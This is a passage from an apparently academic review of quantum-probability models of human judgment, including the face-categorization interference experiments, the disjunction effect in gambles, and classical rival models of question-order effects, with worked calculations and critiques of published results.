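Let $P$ again be the projection onto "yes to A" and $Q$ the projection onto "yes to B". Any belief vector $\psi$ is the sum of its projections onto the two answers to A, so for a person who hears only question B,

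$$Q\psi = QP\psi + Q(I-P)\psi .$$

Call the two pieces on the right $u$ and $v$. As before, their squared lengths are the probabilities of answering yes to B after yes to A and after no to A. Someone who hears both questions therefore says yes to B with probability $\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2$, the classical total. Someone who hears only B says yes with probability

$$\lVert u+v\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2+2\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta ,$$

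where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$. The last term is the interference term. It appears because the quantum rule adds first and squares afterwards. If $P$ and $Q$ commute, $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, the cosine is zero and the classical total returns.

In a small model, "yes to B" may be a single line. Then $u$ and $v$ both lie on that line, and with real coordinates the cosine can only be 1 or −1. Quantum theory allows the coordinates, called amplitudes, to be complex numbers. The squared size of an amplitude is still a probability, but an amplitude also has a phase, an angle with no counterpart in classical probability. The angle $\theta$ is then the difference between two phases.

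Physicists also use the term interference when a particle can reach a detector through either of two slits. *Applying Quantum Principles to Psychology* (Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues, 2014) compares this particle to a person who can reach a decision through either of two beliefs. Asking the person to state the belief before deciding is like observing which slit the particle goes through.

### The face experiment

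The standard test is an experiment on faces that Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009) reported in *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making*. They adapted it from a study by Townsend and colleagues (2000), in which about a quarter of 138 participants showed significant interference effects, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

Busemeyer and his co-authors told 26 students that NASA was sending them to a planet with two colonies, one mostly friendly and one mostly hostile. The students saw 34 photographs of men, half with narrow faces and thick lips and half with wide faces and thin lips. A narrow face belonged to the hostile ("bad") colony 60% of the time, and a wide face to the friendly ("good") one 60% of the time. Attacking was the right action for 70% of bad faces and 30% of good ones. On some trials the students judged the face good or bad before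 choosing to attack or withdraw, and on others they only chose the action.

| | Narrow faces | Wide faces |
|---|---|---|
| Judged good | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Attacked, after judging it good | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Attacked, after judging it bad | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Attacked overall, after judging | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Attacked, when only deciding | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The wide faces show almost no interference effect. For narrow faces the difference is ten points ($p = 0.018$), and 20 of the 26 students showed a difference in that direction. The 69% attack rate is striking because it exceeds both 41% and 63%. The simplest classical account is a Markov model, in which a student asked only for a decision still silently categorizes the face, then chooses an action with a probability that depends on the category. The attack rate would then be a weighted average of 41% and 63%, so it could not reach 69% however the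 student categorized the faces.

The quantum formula has no such difficulty. The two routes to an attack on a narrow face have joint frequencies 0.83 × 0.63 ≈ 0.52 and 0.17 × 0.41 ≈ 0.07, so

$$0.69 = 0.52+0.07+2\sqrt{0.52\times0.07}\,\cos\theta .$$

This gives $\cos\theta\approx0.26$, an angle of about 1.31 radians or 75 degrees. (The published value of the cosine is 0.333, because Busemeyer and colleagues averaged over two versions of the task and adjusted the conditional probabilities to satisfy the model.)

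In the two-dimensional model, "good" and "bad" are perpendicular axes, and "attack" is a third line in the same plane. The probability of attack is the squared cosine of the angle between the good axis and the attack line after a judgment of "good", and the squared sine of that angle after "bad", so the two probabilities must add up to one. For narrow faces the sum is 0.41 + 0.63 = 1.04, which is close enough. For wide faces it is 0.35 + 0.52 = 0.87, about three and a half standard errors too low if the trials are treated as independent. A phase cannot fix this, because it has no effect on trials where the student has judged the face. The paper's closing discussion attributes the failure to the narrow faces, but its data and earlier analysis show that it occurs with the wide ones. The small quantum model therefore fails on the wide faces, where the Markov model succeeds, and roughly fits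 the narrow faces, where the Markov model fails.

Neither model addresses the results of a third set of trials, in which students chose an action first and judged the face afterwards. They attacked 60% of narrow faces. They had not yet reported a category when they chose, so by the quantum account they should have attacked as often as on trials where they only had to decide, but the rates differed by ten points. Busemeyer and colleagues follow Townsend in supposing that people who expect the category question answer it in their heads before they act. That may be right, but the decision-only trials all came in the seventh and last block of the experiment and the two-question trials in the first six, so the difference could also reflect a change late in the session. Busemeyer and colleagues report no systematic change over the first six blocks, which counts against this explanation but does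 not exclude it.

### Larger samples, smaller effects

Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Interference effects of categorization on decision making*, ran three further experiments with a total of 721 people. They found the effect again for faces that were usually bad, but it was smaller. In the first two experiments, with 455 people, it averaged 3.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3). For faces that were usually good, it averaged 0.8 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the third experiment, the effect was three points when the appropriate action was rewarded 60% of the time, and it disappeared when the reward rate was 80%.

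Training may explain part of the shrinkage. The students in 2009 had six training blocks, while later participants had one or two. When Robert Nosofsky repeated the second experiment with 18 people and six training blocks, he found an effect of 11 points.

The smaller effect casts doubt on the most striking feature of the original result. In the second experiment, people attacked 60% of the usually-bad faces when only deciding and 61% after judging a face bad, so the decision-only rate now lies between the two conditional rates. A Markov model could produce that rate if people sorted the faces differently when they didn't have to report a category. Wang and Busemeyer answer that having to report a category should make people attend to it more and sort the faces better, which would raise the attack rate after a judgment, not lower it as this explanation requires. In their first experiment,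 people also sorted faces in the same proportions whether or not they then had to make a decision.

Signal detection theory, another classical approach, treats each face as a point on a map and each response as a region of that map. Someone attacks if the face falls in the attack region, whether or not they have also reported a category, so the theory predicts no interference. It could account for interference if reporting a category shrank the attack region, but then the effect should appear for both kinds of face, and people who show it strongly for one kind should tend to show it for the other. The correlation between the two effects was slightly negative (−0.10).

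The timing problem remained in the later experiments, because decision-only trials still came after the judge-then-decide trials with which Wang and Busemeyer compared them. But practice alone would not explain the whole pattern. As people learned the task, they should have attacked the usually-bad faces more and the usually-good faces less, but attacks on the usually-good faces did not decrease.

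### The belief-action entanglement model

Busemeyer and his colleagues avoided the failure of the two-dimensional model by using four dimensions. The axes of their belief-action entanglement model are good-and-attack, good-and-withdraw, bad-and-attack and bad-and-withdraw. "Attack" is now represented by a plane, and the probabilities of attacking after "good" and after "bad" no longer have to add up to one.

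In the model, the face sets the initial vector. If the person reports a category, the vector projects onto the two axes for that category; otherwise it keeps components on all four. The person then deliberates, and the vector rotates for a fixed time under the Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum states change over time. The rotation depends partly on the payoffs, which turn the person towards attacking if the face is bad and withdrawing if it is good. It also depends on a tendency to bring beliefs and actions into agreement, so that someone inclined to attack also comes to think the face is bad. Psychologists call this cognitive dissonance reduction, and the parameter $\gamma$ sets its strength.

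Interference needs both forces. When $\gamma=0$, the vectors that reach "attack" through "good" and through "bad" stay at right angles. Raising $\gamma$ above zero entangles belief and action, meaning that neither state can be described separately, and makes the two vectors overlap. Adding the same pull to a four-state Markov model produces no interference, because the model's equations act directly on probabilities and the decision-only figure is still an average of the other two.

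The 2009 version of the model had four parameters to fit four observed proportions for each type of face, so Busemeyer and colleagues fixed one parameter per type to make the fit a test of the model. For wide faces they set $\gamma$ to zero, which removed the interference, and the model matched the data exactly. For narrow faces they fixed a payoff parameter instead, and the model gave attack rates of 57% after judging and 74% when only deciding, a difference of 17 points compared with ten in the data. They called using three parameters for four data points "not very impressive at this point" and said they could not explain why only narrow faces showed the effect.

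The 2016 version is harder to fit, because one set of parameters has to cover both kinds of face and a new type of trial on which the experimenter tells people the category. Wang and Busemeyer print the average predictions of this model and of a matching Markov model beside the data. The quantum model produces a positive interference effect for usually-bad faces and none for usually-good ones, but the two models predict the proportions themselves about equally accurately. Over the 36 proportions in the second and third experiments, the typical error (root mean square) is 5.5 percentage points for the Markov model and 5.7 for the quantum one. The quantum model is much closer when the reward rate is 60%, and the Markov model is closer at 70% and 80%. In the second experiment, for example, people attacked 53% of the usually-good faces that they had judged bad, while the Markov model predicts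 56% and the quantum model 67%. This comparison is cruder than a fit to each person's choices, but it shows that the quantum model gets a difference of three or four points right while missing some of the underlying frequencies by more than ten.

### A classical model with second thoughts

Tull and Ozawa prove that some classical model with state change can reproduce essentially any record of successive decisions, so the important question is whether a psychologically sensible one can. In *A comparison of quantum and multinomial processing tree models*, Fisher, Houpt and colleagues (2022) propose the Judgment Revision model as a candidate. It is a processing tree, a branching diagram of mental steps with a probability on each branch.

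The person first sorts the face, choosing its more likely category with probability $j$. With probability $c$ they are certain of this and keep it; otherwise they switch to the other category. Then they attack with a probability that depends on the kind of face and on the category they have ended up with. For a face that is usually bad, write $a_b$ and $a_g$ for the probability of attack after a final verdict of bad or good. Someone who has said "bad" attacks with probability

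$$c\,a_b+(1-c)\,a_g ,$$

because some of those who said "bad" have thought better of it.

If $c$ is the same on every trial, there is no interference between reporting a category and leaving it unspoken. Fisher and colleagues therefore allow one exception. When a person says aloud that a usually-bad face is good, they are more certain, with probability $c_k>c$, than when they think the same thing silently. Subtracting the two totals leaves

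$$\text{interference}=(1-j)(c_k-c)(a_b-a_g),$$

which is positive as long as people attack more often when they believe a face is bad. In words, some people who silently take a usually-bad face for a good one change their minds and attack, while those who have said "good" stick to it.

The formula limits how much interference the model can produce. On trials where the experimenter supplied the category, people attacked 69% of the usually-bad faces labelled bad and 40% of those labelled good, and these rates can serve as $a_b$ and $a_g$. Their 61% attack rate after saying "bad" then implies $c\approx0.72$. They judged 24% of these faces good, so even with $c_k$ at its maximum of one, the interference is about two points, half of the four that Wang and Busemeyer observed. A joint fit to all the data can come closer by shifting the other values slightly. The original ten-point effect is harder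 to reproduce. Given the students' other responses to narrow faces, the tree can raise the decision-only rate to at most about 66%, and only if they attacked every face they finally believed to be bad. This falls short of the observed 69% by no more than the standard error of the effect.

Fisher and colleagues report that their tree and the entanglement model fit the data about equally well. They count seven free parameters in the tree (four attack probabilities, $j$, $c$ and $c_k$) and five in the entanglement model (three payoff parameters, $j$ and $\gamma$), for the twelve proportions in an experiment like Wang and Busemeyer's second. They then asked which other patterns of interference effects each model could have fitted. There are 81 possible patterns, because the effect can be positive, negative or absent for each of the four combinations of two kinds of face and two ways of fixing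 the category.

| Model | Patterns it can produce (of 81) | Concentration (1 = least flexible) |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement, usual constraint | 27 | 0.868 |
| Entanglement, constraint removed | 81 | 0.656 |
| Tree, certainty the same throughout | 9 | 0.910 |
| Tree, one certainty allowed to differ | 27 | 0.791 |

The models in the first and last rows can produce exactly the same 27 patterns. The concentration figure measures how unevenly a model's parameter settings are spread over those patterns, and by that measure the quantum model is less flexible. Another advantage of the quantum model is that its payoff parameters let it predict what happens when the rewards change, whereas the tree needs new attack probabilities for each reward rate.

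Only the usually-bad faces show interference after a spoken judgment. This is the fact that most needs explaining, but both models assume it. The tree gives extra certainty to one judgment about one kind of face, and Fisher and colleagues justify this from the attack rates the model is meant to explain. When the face is usually good, the entanglement model makes the payoffs of attacking equal and opposite for the two categories, which rules out interference. It lifts this restriction when the face is usually bad. Neither asymmetry follows from the rules of the task, in which the two kinds of face are mirror images.

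### The disjunction effect

The largest interference effect in this literature comes from a gambling experiment. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) asked people to imagine that they had just played a gamble with even odds of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them the same gamble again. The share who accepted was 69% when they were told they had won the first round, 59% when they were told they had lost, and only 36% when they did not know the outcome. Asking different people about each case gave nearly the same figures.

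This looks irrational because it violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which someone who would take the gamble after a win and also after a loss should take it without knowing which has happened. Tversky and Shafir thought that people gamble after a win because they have money to spare and after a loss because they want to recover their money, but that neither reason comes clearly to mind while the outcome is unknown. They named the drop the disjunction effect.

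Here, learning an outcome corresponds to answering a first question. With a fair coin, the classical total is 64%, so the interference is −28 points and the cosine is about −0.44. The two-dimensional quantum model fails because it requires the two conditional probabilities to sum to 1, and they sum to 0.69 + 0.59 = 1.28. It fails by more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Shafir and Tversky found that 97% of players defected when they knew their opponent had defected, 84% when they knew their opponent had cooperated, and 63% when they did not know. The four-dimensional model was first built for this game.

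The result for gambles has been hard to replicate. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) found no significant effect with the original stakes, with lower stakes or with real money. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, suspected that the effect depended on the order of the questions and on people's attitude to risk. In their main experiment, 1,119 online participants provided complete records, and 822 of them passed the attention checks. Each participant considered imaginary second gambles at five levels of stakes, after winning the first gamble, after losing it and without knowing its outcome. About half saw the gambles with known outcomes in the first block and those with unknown outcomes in the second, and the rest saw the blocks in reverse order.

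The study prints how often people gave each combination of answers at Tversky and Shafir's stakes. Adding these up gives the share who accepted:

| | After a win | After a loss | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir (98 people) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Known outcomes first (407 people) | 60% | 73% | 67% |
| Unknown outcomes first (415 people) | 58% | 65% | 70% |

The results show nothing like the original drop. Across all stakes, participants who saw the unknown-outcome block first accepted more gambles when they did not know the outcome than when they did. This highly significant difference is the reverse of the disjunction effect. Broekaert and colleagues separated the 393 people who had accepted all ten single gambles from the 429 who had refused at least one. The first group did not reliably show either the disjunction effect or its reverse. The second, more cautious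 group clearly showed the reversed effect when the unknown block came first. When the known block came first, they showed a small drop in the classic direction, which was borderline significant ($p = 0.045$, or 0.062 with a correction for ties).

The study compares three models of these choices, each using nine parameters to fit 30 proportions, with separate fits for the two groups. The logistic model turns a weighted average of the gamble's value after a win and after a loss into a probability of accepting. The Markov and quantum-like models are versions of the four-state models for faces, with win and lose in place of good and bad. They differ mainly in how experience of the known block affects the unknown one. That experience produces a weighted average of the "won" and "lost" states in the Markov model, where the ninth parameter is the weight, and a superposition of them in the quantum-like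 model, where the ninth parameter is the phase between the two.

| Misfit ($G$; lower is better) | Less cautious | More cautious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 62.15 | 61.00 | 123.15 |
| Markov | 70.96 | 52.77 | 123.73 |
| Quantum-like | 18.96 | 23.23 | 42.19 |

With 30 proportions and nine parameters, a correct model would score about 21 in each group if all the answers were independent. The quantum-like model scores close to that, and its rivals fit much worse. Broekaert and colleagues conclude that, at least in some cases, a satisfactory explanation requires quantum principles.

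That conclusion is too strong. The result shows that the quantum-like model beats two classical models that, by construction, cannot put the unknown case outside the range of the known ones. The data also suggest a simpler cause. In the table, each of the three acceptance rates is lower when its block comes second: 58% against 60% after a win, 65% against 73% after a loss, and 67% against 70% with the outcome unknown. If people grew less willing to gamble as the session went on, acceptance in the unknown case would look high when that block came first and low when it came second, which is the pattern among the cautious participants. None of the three models includes such a decline. The single gambles, which people saw in both blocks, would be a good way to test for one.

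### What a fitted phase says about the mind

The interference formula by itself excludes very little. The cosine can take any value from −1 to 1, so the two joint frequencies for narrow faces are compatible with a decision-only attack rate anywhere between 21% and 97%. For Tversky and Shafir's gambles, the formula allows every rate from just above zero to 100%. Any rate within these limits has a matching phase, which only restates the observed discrepancy as an angle. The formula does not explain why the cosine is 0.26 for narrow faces, 0.04 for wide ones and −0.44 for the gambles.

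Advocates of the quantum model interpret the phase psychologically. They hold that a person who has not had to categorize a face has no definite belief about it, and that both possibilities influence the decision until the person reports a category. In a Markov model, the person always has a definite belief, which the experimenter cannot see. The two accounts differ, but a phase calculated from one attack rate is not evidence for the quantum account, because the tree model produces a similar rate from definite beliefs that people sometimes revise.

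A phase would be more informative if something other than the interference effect fixed its value. Pothos and Busemeyer (2022), in *Quantum Cognition*, reply that this is true of the richer models for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for faces, where the payoffs and the principle of cognitive dissonance determine the sign and size of the interference. The best support for this is that one psychological principle covers interference in both directions. The interference is positive in the face task and negative in the gambles and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but $\gamma$ has the same sign in all three and always pulls beliefs towards the intended action.

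But researchers still set the strength of the pull by fitting it to the data. *An evidential dynamical model to predict the interference effect*, which presents a rival account, objects that the degree of entanglement is artificially defined. In their 2014 paper, Busemeyer and colleagues wrote that they had expected an interference effect for faces but could not predict its direction or size.

They then used the estimate to make a prediction. In a fresh experiment with 246 people, the effect for usually-bad faces was six points. On their theory, telling someone the category changes the state in the same way as asking for it, so trials on which the experimenter supplied the category should show the same effect. The effect on those trials was five points. This is the right kind of test, but it does not distinguish between the theories. In Wang and Busemeyer's experiment with the same two types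 of trial, the Markov model also predicts a five-point effect when people are told the category. People judge a usually-bad face to be bad about three times in four, while the experimenter calls it bad only 60% of the time, so they attack less on average when told. The assumption that telling and asking change the state in the same way was not well supported either. In that experiment, people attacked 69% of usually-bad faces when told the faces were bad, and 61% when they had judged them bad themselves.

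## Classical models that reproduce the order effects

A classical account of question order must let the first answer alter the second, yet keep the share of people who give the same answer to both questions equal in both orders. Since Wang, Solloway and colleagues asked for such a model in 2014, researchers have proposed at least four. All involve a change of state, but they differ in what changes: how far people stick to a private opinion, which memories come to mind, or how strongly people hold their beliefs.

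### Repeat-choice models

Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) proposed classical models of order effects in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*. Fisher, Borghetti and colleagues describe the basic design of these models in *An ACT-R Model of Order Effects*. Every respondent has a private opinion on each question, and the first answer reports the respondent's opinion on the first question. With probability $1-r$, the second answer also reports the respondent's private opinion. With probability $r$, the respondent considers something further, then either repeats the first answer (probability $s$) or gives the opposite one (probability $1-s$).

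Let $p_{yy}$ and $p_{nn}$ be the shares of people whose private opinions are yes to both and no to both, and let $a$ and $b$ be the total shares who privately say yes to A and to B. When A comes first,

$$P(A_yB_y)=(1-r)\,p_{yy}+rs\,a,\qquad P(A_nB_n)=(1-r)\,p_{nn}+rs\,(1-a).$$

The sum is $(1-r)(p_{yy}+p_{nn})+rs$. It doesn't depend on $a$, so it is the same when B comes first, and the QQ equality holds for every value of $r$ and $s$. Asking B first still changes the share of "yes, yes" answers by $rs(b-a)$, which is an order effect.

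Hand-picked values come close to reproducing the results of the Clinton and Gore poll. In one example, 52% of respondents privately trust both men, 1% trust only Clinton, 24% trust only Gore and 23% trust neither, with $r=0.40$ and $s=0.82$.

| Answers | Clinton first: model | Clinton first: poll | Gore first: model | Gore first: poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.486 | 0.490 | 0.561 | 0.563 |
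| Yes to Clinton only | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Yes to Gore only | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| No to both | 0.292 | 0.289 | 0.217 | 0.213 |

Every figure is within half a percentage point of the poll result. The model has five free parameters (three shares, $r$ and $s$) and the poll has six independent figures, so the fit tests only the equality. Still, the model is a counterexample to the claim that classical probability cannot produce such a table.

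This simple tree fails on some of the other polls. It can never widen the gap between two shares, so it cannot produce Moore's contrast effect. That failure is only weak evidence against the tree, because the joint answers in the Gingrich and Dole poll do not differ significantly between the two orders (chi-square 4.4 with three degrees of freedom, $p\approx0.22$). The Gallup poll on racial hostility is stronger evidence. When the question about whites came first, only 1.7% of respondents said that many whites were hostile but that not many blacks were. In the tree, everyone who contrasts after a first "yes" gives that pair of answers, so contrast must be rare. The two shares could then rise by a combined total of only about one point, but in the poll they rose by 22.

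The failure comes from giving everyone the same $r$ and $s$. Suppose 40% of people privately think both groups are hostile, 2% think only whites are, 6% think only blacks are, and 52% think neither is. Suppose also that 21% of those who think neither is hostile say that the first group they are asked about is mostly free of hostility, but then say that the second is hostile. Everyone else reports their private opinion.

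| Answers | Whites first: model | Whites first: poll | Blacks first: model | Blacks first: poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hostile | 0.400 | 0.399 | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| Only whites hostile | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.129 | 0.138 |
| Only blacks hostile | 0.169 | 0.161 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Neither hostile | 0.411 | 0.423 | 0.411 | 0.401 |

The fit is now good, and the equality still holds exactly because it holds for each kind of person. Kellen and colleagues point out that, in general, pooling different respondents can lead researchers to wrongly reject classical models that would fit those respondents separately. They note that the quantum model is less exposed to this problem.

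If someone has a private answer to each question and answers the first one honestly, their second answer may still differ from their private one. When it does, a matching pair of answers becomes a non-matching one, or the reverse. The total of matching answers is therefore the same in both orders, as the equality requires, as long as each kind of person is equally likely to depart from their private answer whichever question comes second.

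A survey can pass the test even if this condition holds only approximately. Suppose people repeat a first "yes" more readily than a first "no", so that $rs$ is 0.1 higher after a "yes". The equality then fails by $0.1\times(b-a)$, which for Clinton and Gore is 2.3 points, too small for a poll of 879 people to detect. Kellen and colleagues therefore say that some of their models predict the equality exactly and others make it very likely. They report that their models fit the surveys about as well overall as the quantum model does.

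The tree's drawback is its flexibility. If each of the four combinations of private opinions has its own rate of departure, the tree has seven free parameters, more than one split poll can determine. Like the quantum model, it then places few constraints on the results beyond the equality. Finding out who departs and how often would require repeated answers from the same people.

### Noise, priming and three identities

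Costello and Watts approach the equality from research on how people estimate probabilities. In their "probability theory plus noise" model, a person judges how likely an event is by drawing a sample of items from memory and counting the proportion in which the event occurs. The reasoning is sound, but memory is unreliable, and the person misreads each item with probability $d$, which is below one half. The average estimate of an event with true probability $P(A)$ is then

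$$P_*(A)=(1-2d)\,P(A)+d .$$

Noise pulls every estimate towards 50%. In some combinations of estimates these biases cancel, and in others they add up. Costello and Watts describe three "invariant identities", relations that hold among people's answers even though the individual answers are biased. They are the QQ equality; the addition law, $P(A)+P(B)=P(A\text{ and }B)+P(A\text{ or }B)$; and Bayes' rule, in the form they use, $P(B\mid A)P(A)=P(A\mid B)P(B)$.

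They tested the last two in experiments where people estimated the probabilities of weather events, such as "cold" and "rainy", or of future events, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. Classical probability without noise requires a value of zero in every row below.

| Combination of estimates | Noise model | Weather, group 1 | Weather, group 2 | Future events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
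| $P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| $P(A\text{ and }B)+P(A\text{ and not }B)-P(A)$ | $d$ | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| $P(A\text{ and }B)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(B)$ | $d$ | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| $P(B\mid A)P(A)-P(A\mid B)P(B)$ | 0 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| $P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\mid B)P(B)$ | about $d/2$ | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| $P(A\text{ and }B)-P(B\mid A)P(A)$ | about $d/2$ | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

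One number, $d$, accounts for the whole pattern. In the first row, two estimates with a bias of $+d$ offset two with a bias of $-d$. In the second row, two positive biases and one negative one add up to $d$. The addition law also holds approximately for nearly all of the 16 pairs of events individually. The largest deviation is −0.19, for a pair about European poverty and unemployment. An independent study by Fisher and Wolfe, using 34 personality descriptions, found average deviations of −0.03 from the addition law and −0.01 from Bayes' rule.

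The size of $d$ is harder to believe. It is about 0.4 for the future events, which, taken literally, means that people would give an impossible event an average probability of 40%. Costello and Watts allow slightly more noise for combined events than for single ones, which would lower the figure somewhat.

The quantum model does badly on the same data. For compatible events, it predicts zero in every row. For incompatible events, a person has to consider A and B one after the other. If they use the same order when judging every combination, the probabilities of "both", "only A" and "only B" add up to the probability of "A or B", as in classical theory. The first three rows must then sum to zero for each person, and so for any average, even if some people start with A and others with B. The observed sums are 0.49, 0.51 and 0.74.

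In the quantum model, the value for Bayes' rule equals the order effect on "A and B", since $P(B\mid A)P(A)$ is the probability of two yeses when A is asked first and $P(A\mid B)P(B)$ is that probability when B is asked first. The observed value is close to zero. This is weaker evidence against the model than the failure of the sum, because order effects in opposite directions could cancel when averaged over people.

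*Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning* (Costello and Watts, 2017) concludes that the quantum model is "in principle unable" to explain these results. That is true of the quantum model without noise, but a noiseless classical model fails in the same way. The classical model explains the results only by assuming that people misread their memories, and a quantum modeller could add the same assumption. *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a quantum model as an alternative to the accounts based on sampling error.

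Costello and Watts point out that quantum modellers treat the probabilities in their models as people's estimates when they explain the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge "A and B" more probable than B alone. This makes it hard for them to object that these experiments asked for numbers while the quantum model of question order concerns yes-or-no answers.

### Does priming give the equality?

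The noise model has no place for order, so Costello and Watts extend it. After someone has judged B, the memories they counted as instances of B are still active, and with a strength $s$ these memories are more likely to enter the sample for A. (This $s$ has nothing to do with the one in the repeat-choice tree.) The average estimate of A just after B becomes

$$P_{BA}(A)=P_*(A)+k,\qquad k=s\,(1-2d)^2\,[P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A)P(B)].$$

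The bracket is positive if A and B tend to go together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent. To apply this to polls, Costello and Watts assume that the chance of a "yes" is proportional to the judged probability. Their derivation of the QQ equality then multiplies the chance of a "yes" to B by the raised chance of a "yes" to A, and does the same for "no":

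$$P_*(B)\,[P_*(A)+k]\;+\;[1-P_*(B)]\,[1-P_*(A)+k].$$

This simplifies to the chance of matching answers without priming, plus $k$. Neither part depends on the order, because the association between A and B is symmetric.

This derivation has a sign error. If priming raises the overall chance of a "yes" to A by $k$, it must lower the chance of a "no" by $k$, but the expression raises both. With the sign corrected, the total probability of matching answers differs between the two orders by $2k[P_*(B)-P_*(A)]$, so the equality generally fails.

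The argument can be repaired if the priming depends on the answer. A person who says yes to B has instances of B in mind, and a person who says no has counterexamples. Then $k$ raises the chance of a repeated answer in both cases, and the equality follows. But the overall change in A becomes $k[2P_*(B)-1]$ instead of $k$, and this can be negative even when A and B are positively associated.

The difference matters because the model's most interesting prediction, the direction of an order effect, comes from the formula without the repair. The quantum model cannot predict this direction. Costello and Watts predict that support for A will rise after a question about B if the two are positively associated and fall if they are negatively associated. Across the 72 data sets of 2014, they found a correlation of 0.41 ($p=0.0004$) between the size of the association and the change in A. In the 17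 data sets with the largest order effects, the correlation was 0.71.

Some of that correlation is an artefact. The calculations of both quantities add the share of people who said yes to both questions when B came first and subtract the share who said yes to A when A came first. Chance errors in these shares therefore push the two quantities in the same direction, which would produce some correlation even if order had no effect. This should matter less among the 17 large effects, so the correlation of 0.71 is the better evidence.

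The formula also makes a wrong prediction about the best-known case. Since $k$ is the same whichever question comes second, the shares for both questions should move by the same amount in the same direction. People who trusted Clinton tended to trust Gore, so both men should have gained from coming second. Clinton gained 5.3 points and Gore lost 9.5. The gap between these two changes is 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The repaired version can accommodate Gore's loss if priming is strongest among people inclined to distrust Clinton, but it does not predict the loss. The original formula fits the poll on racial hostility much better, since the answers there were positively associated and both shares rose by similar amounts.

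The noise model implies that the conjunction fallacy should appear in average estimates only when the estimated probability of "A and B" is below one half. Yearsley and Trueblood's study of the 2016 primaries is further evidence against the model, because it found the fallacy when that estimate was above one half. Costello and Watts reply that their prediction was for questions without a fixed order of presentation.

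### Spreading activation in ACT-R

ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a general computer framework for simulating human memory, perception and action. John Anderson and colleagues developed it for other purposes, so it is a fairer test than a model designed around the equality. Fisher and colleagues asked whether ACT-R's ordinary rules for retrieving memories would produce order effects.

In their model a person remembers some true and some false statements by each politician. Asked whether Clinton is honest, they retrieve one statement by Clinton, and answer yes if it is true and no if it is false. With $T_c$ true and $F_c$ false statements in memory, the chance of a "yes" is $T_c/(T_c+F_c)$. The retrieved statement stays in mind, and activation spreads from it to all statements with the same truth value, including Gore's. After a "yes" to Clinton,

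$$P(\text{yes to Gore})=\frac{w\,T_g}{w\,T_g+F_g},\qquad w=\frac{z}{(T_c+T_g+1)^h}.$$

The constants $z$ and $h$ set the strength of the activation. The denominator of $w$ spreads the activation over all the true statements, so each gets less when there are many. After a "no", the weight applies to Gore's false statements, with the number of false statements in the denominator.

For example, a person might remember one true and one false statement by Clinton, and three true and one false by Gore. With $z=10$ and $h=1$, the weight is 2 after a "yes" and 3.33 after a "no".

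| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.429 | 0.500 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| Yes to Gore only | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| No to both | 0.263 | 0.192 |

Moving from first to second raises Clinton from 50% to 56% and lowers Gore from 75% to 67%. "Yes, yes" is seven points higher with Gore first and "no, no" is seven points lower, so the total share of matching answers is 0.692 in both orders. This pattern closely resembles the Gallup poll's, and it comes simply from a tendency to recall similar things together.

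The near-perfect equality is partly luck, because the example meets neither of the two conditions that Fisher and colleagues say guarantee it. One is that the ratio of true to false statements is the same for both politicians, in which case the matching answers show no order effect. The other is that the memories are mirror images, with as many true statements by Clinton as false ones by Gore, and as many false statements by Clinton as true ones by Gore. The equality fails for someone who remembers only one false statement by Clinton, and one true and one false by Gore. This person always says no to Clinton. If Clinton comes first, that answer makes a "no" to Gore more likely, and the two answers match 77% of the time. If Gore comes first, they match 50% of the time.

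To see how common such violations are, Fisher and colleagues calculated the difference for all 2,401 memories with zero to six statements of each kind. The difference was within five percentage points for about 68% of them and within ten for about 77%. The rest were spread fairly evenly out to about 40 points. Roughly a third of the memories therefore break the equality by more than five points, which is close to the smallest difference a poll the size of the Clinton and Gore one could detect if everyone had such a memory.

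These percentages are not estimates of how often a real survey should violate the equality. Nobody knows how the 2,401 memories are distributed among the public, and a survey averages over people whose violations may have opposite signs. The percentages also include memories that produce hardly any order effect, for which a small violation means little. Fisher and colleagues have not fitted the model to data. They consider the existing surveys unsuitable because nobody measured what the respondents remembered, and they propose an experiment that would control the contents of memory. The experiment would be worth doing because the quantum model predicts that the equality holds whatever people have learned.

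### Updating correlated beliefs

Moreira and de Barros (2021), in *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates*, treat answering as a small experiment on oneself. A person may hold beliefs about Clinton and Gore without having examined them. Being asked about Clinton makes them reflect, and the reflection counts as new evidence. If the two beliefs are correlated, the opinion of Gore shifts as well. (This is not a Bayesian model in the sense used so far, because answering changes the person's state.)

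Three numbers describe the initial beliefs: $a$ and $b$, the probabilities of yes to A and to B, and $c$, the probability of yes to both. Reflecting on A multiplies the probability of every combination by the person's present confidence in the answer to A that it contains, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Someone who leans towards yes therefore leans further. The probability of yes to B changes by

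$$\frac{(2a-1)(c-ab)}{2a^2-2a+1}.$$

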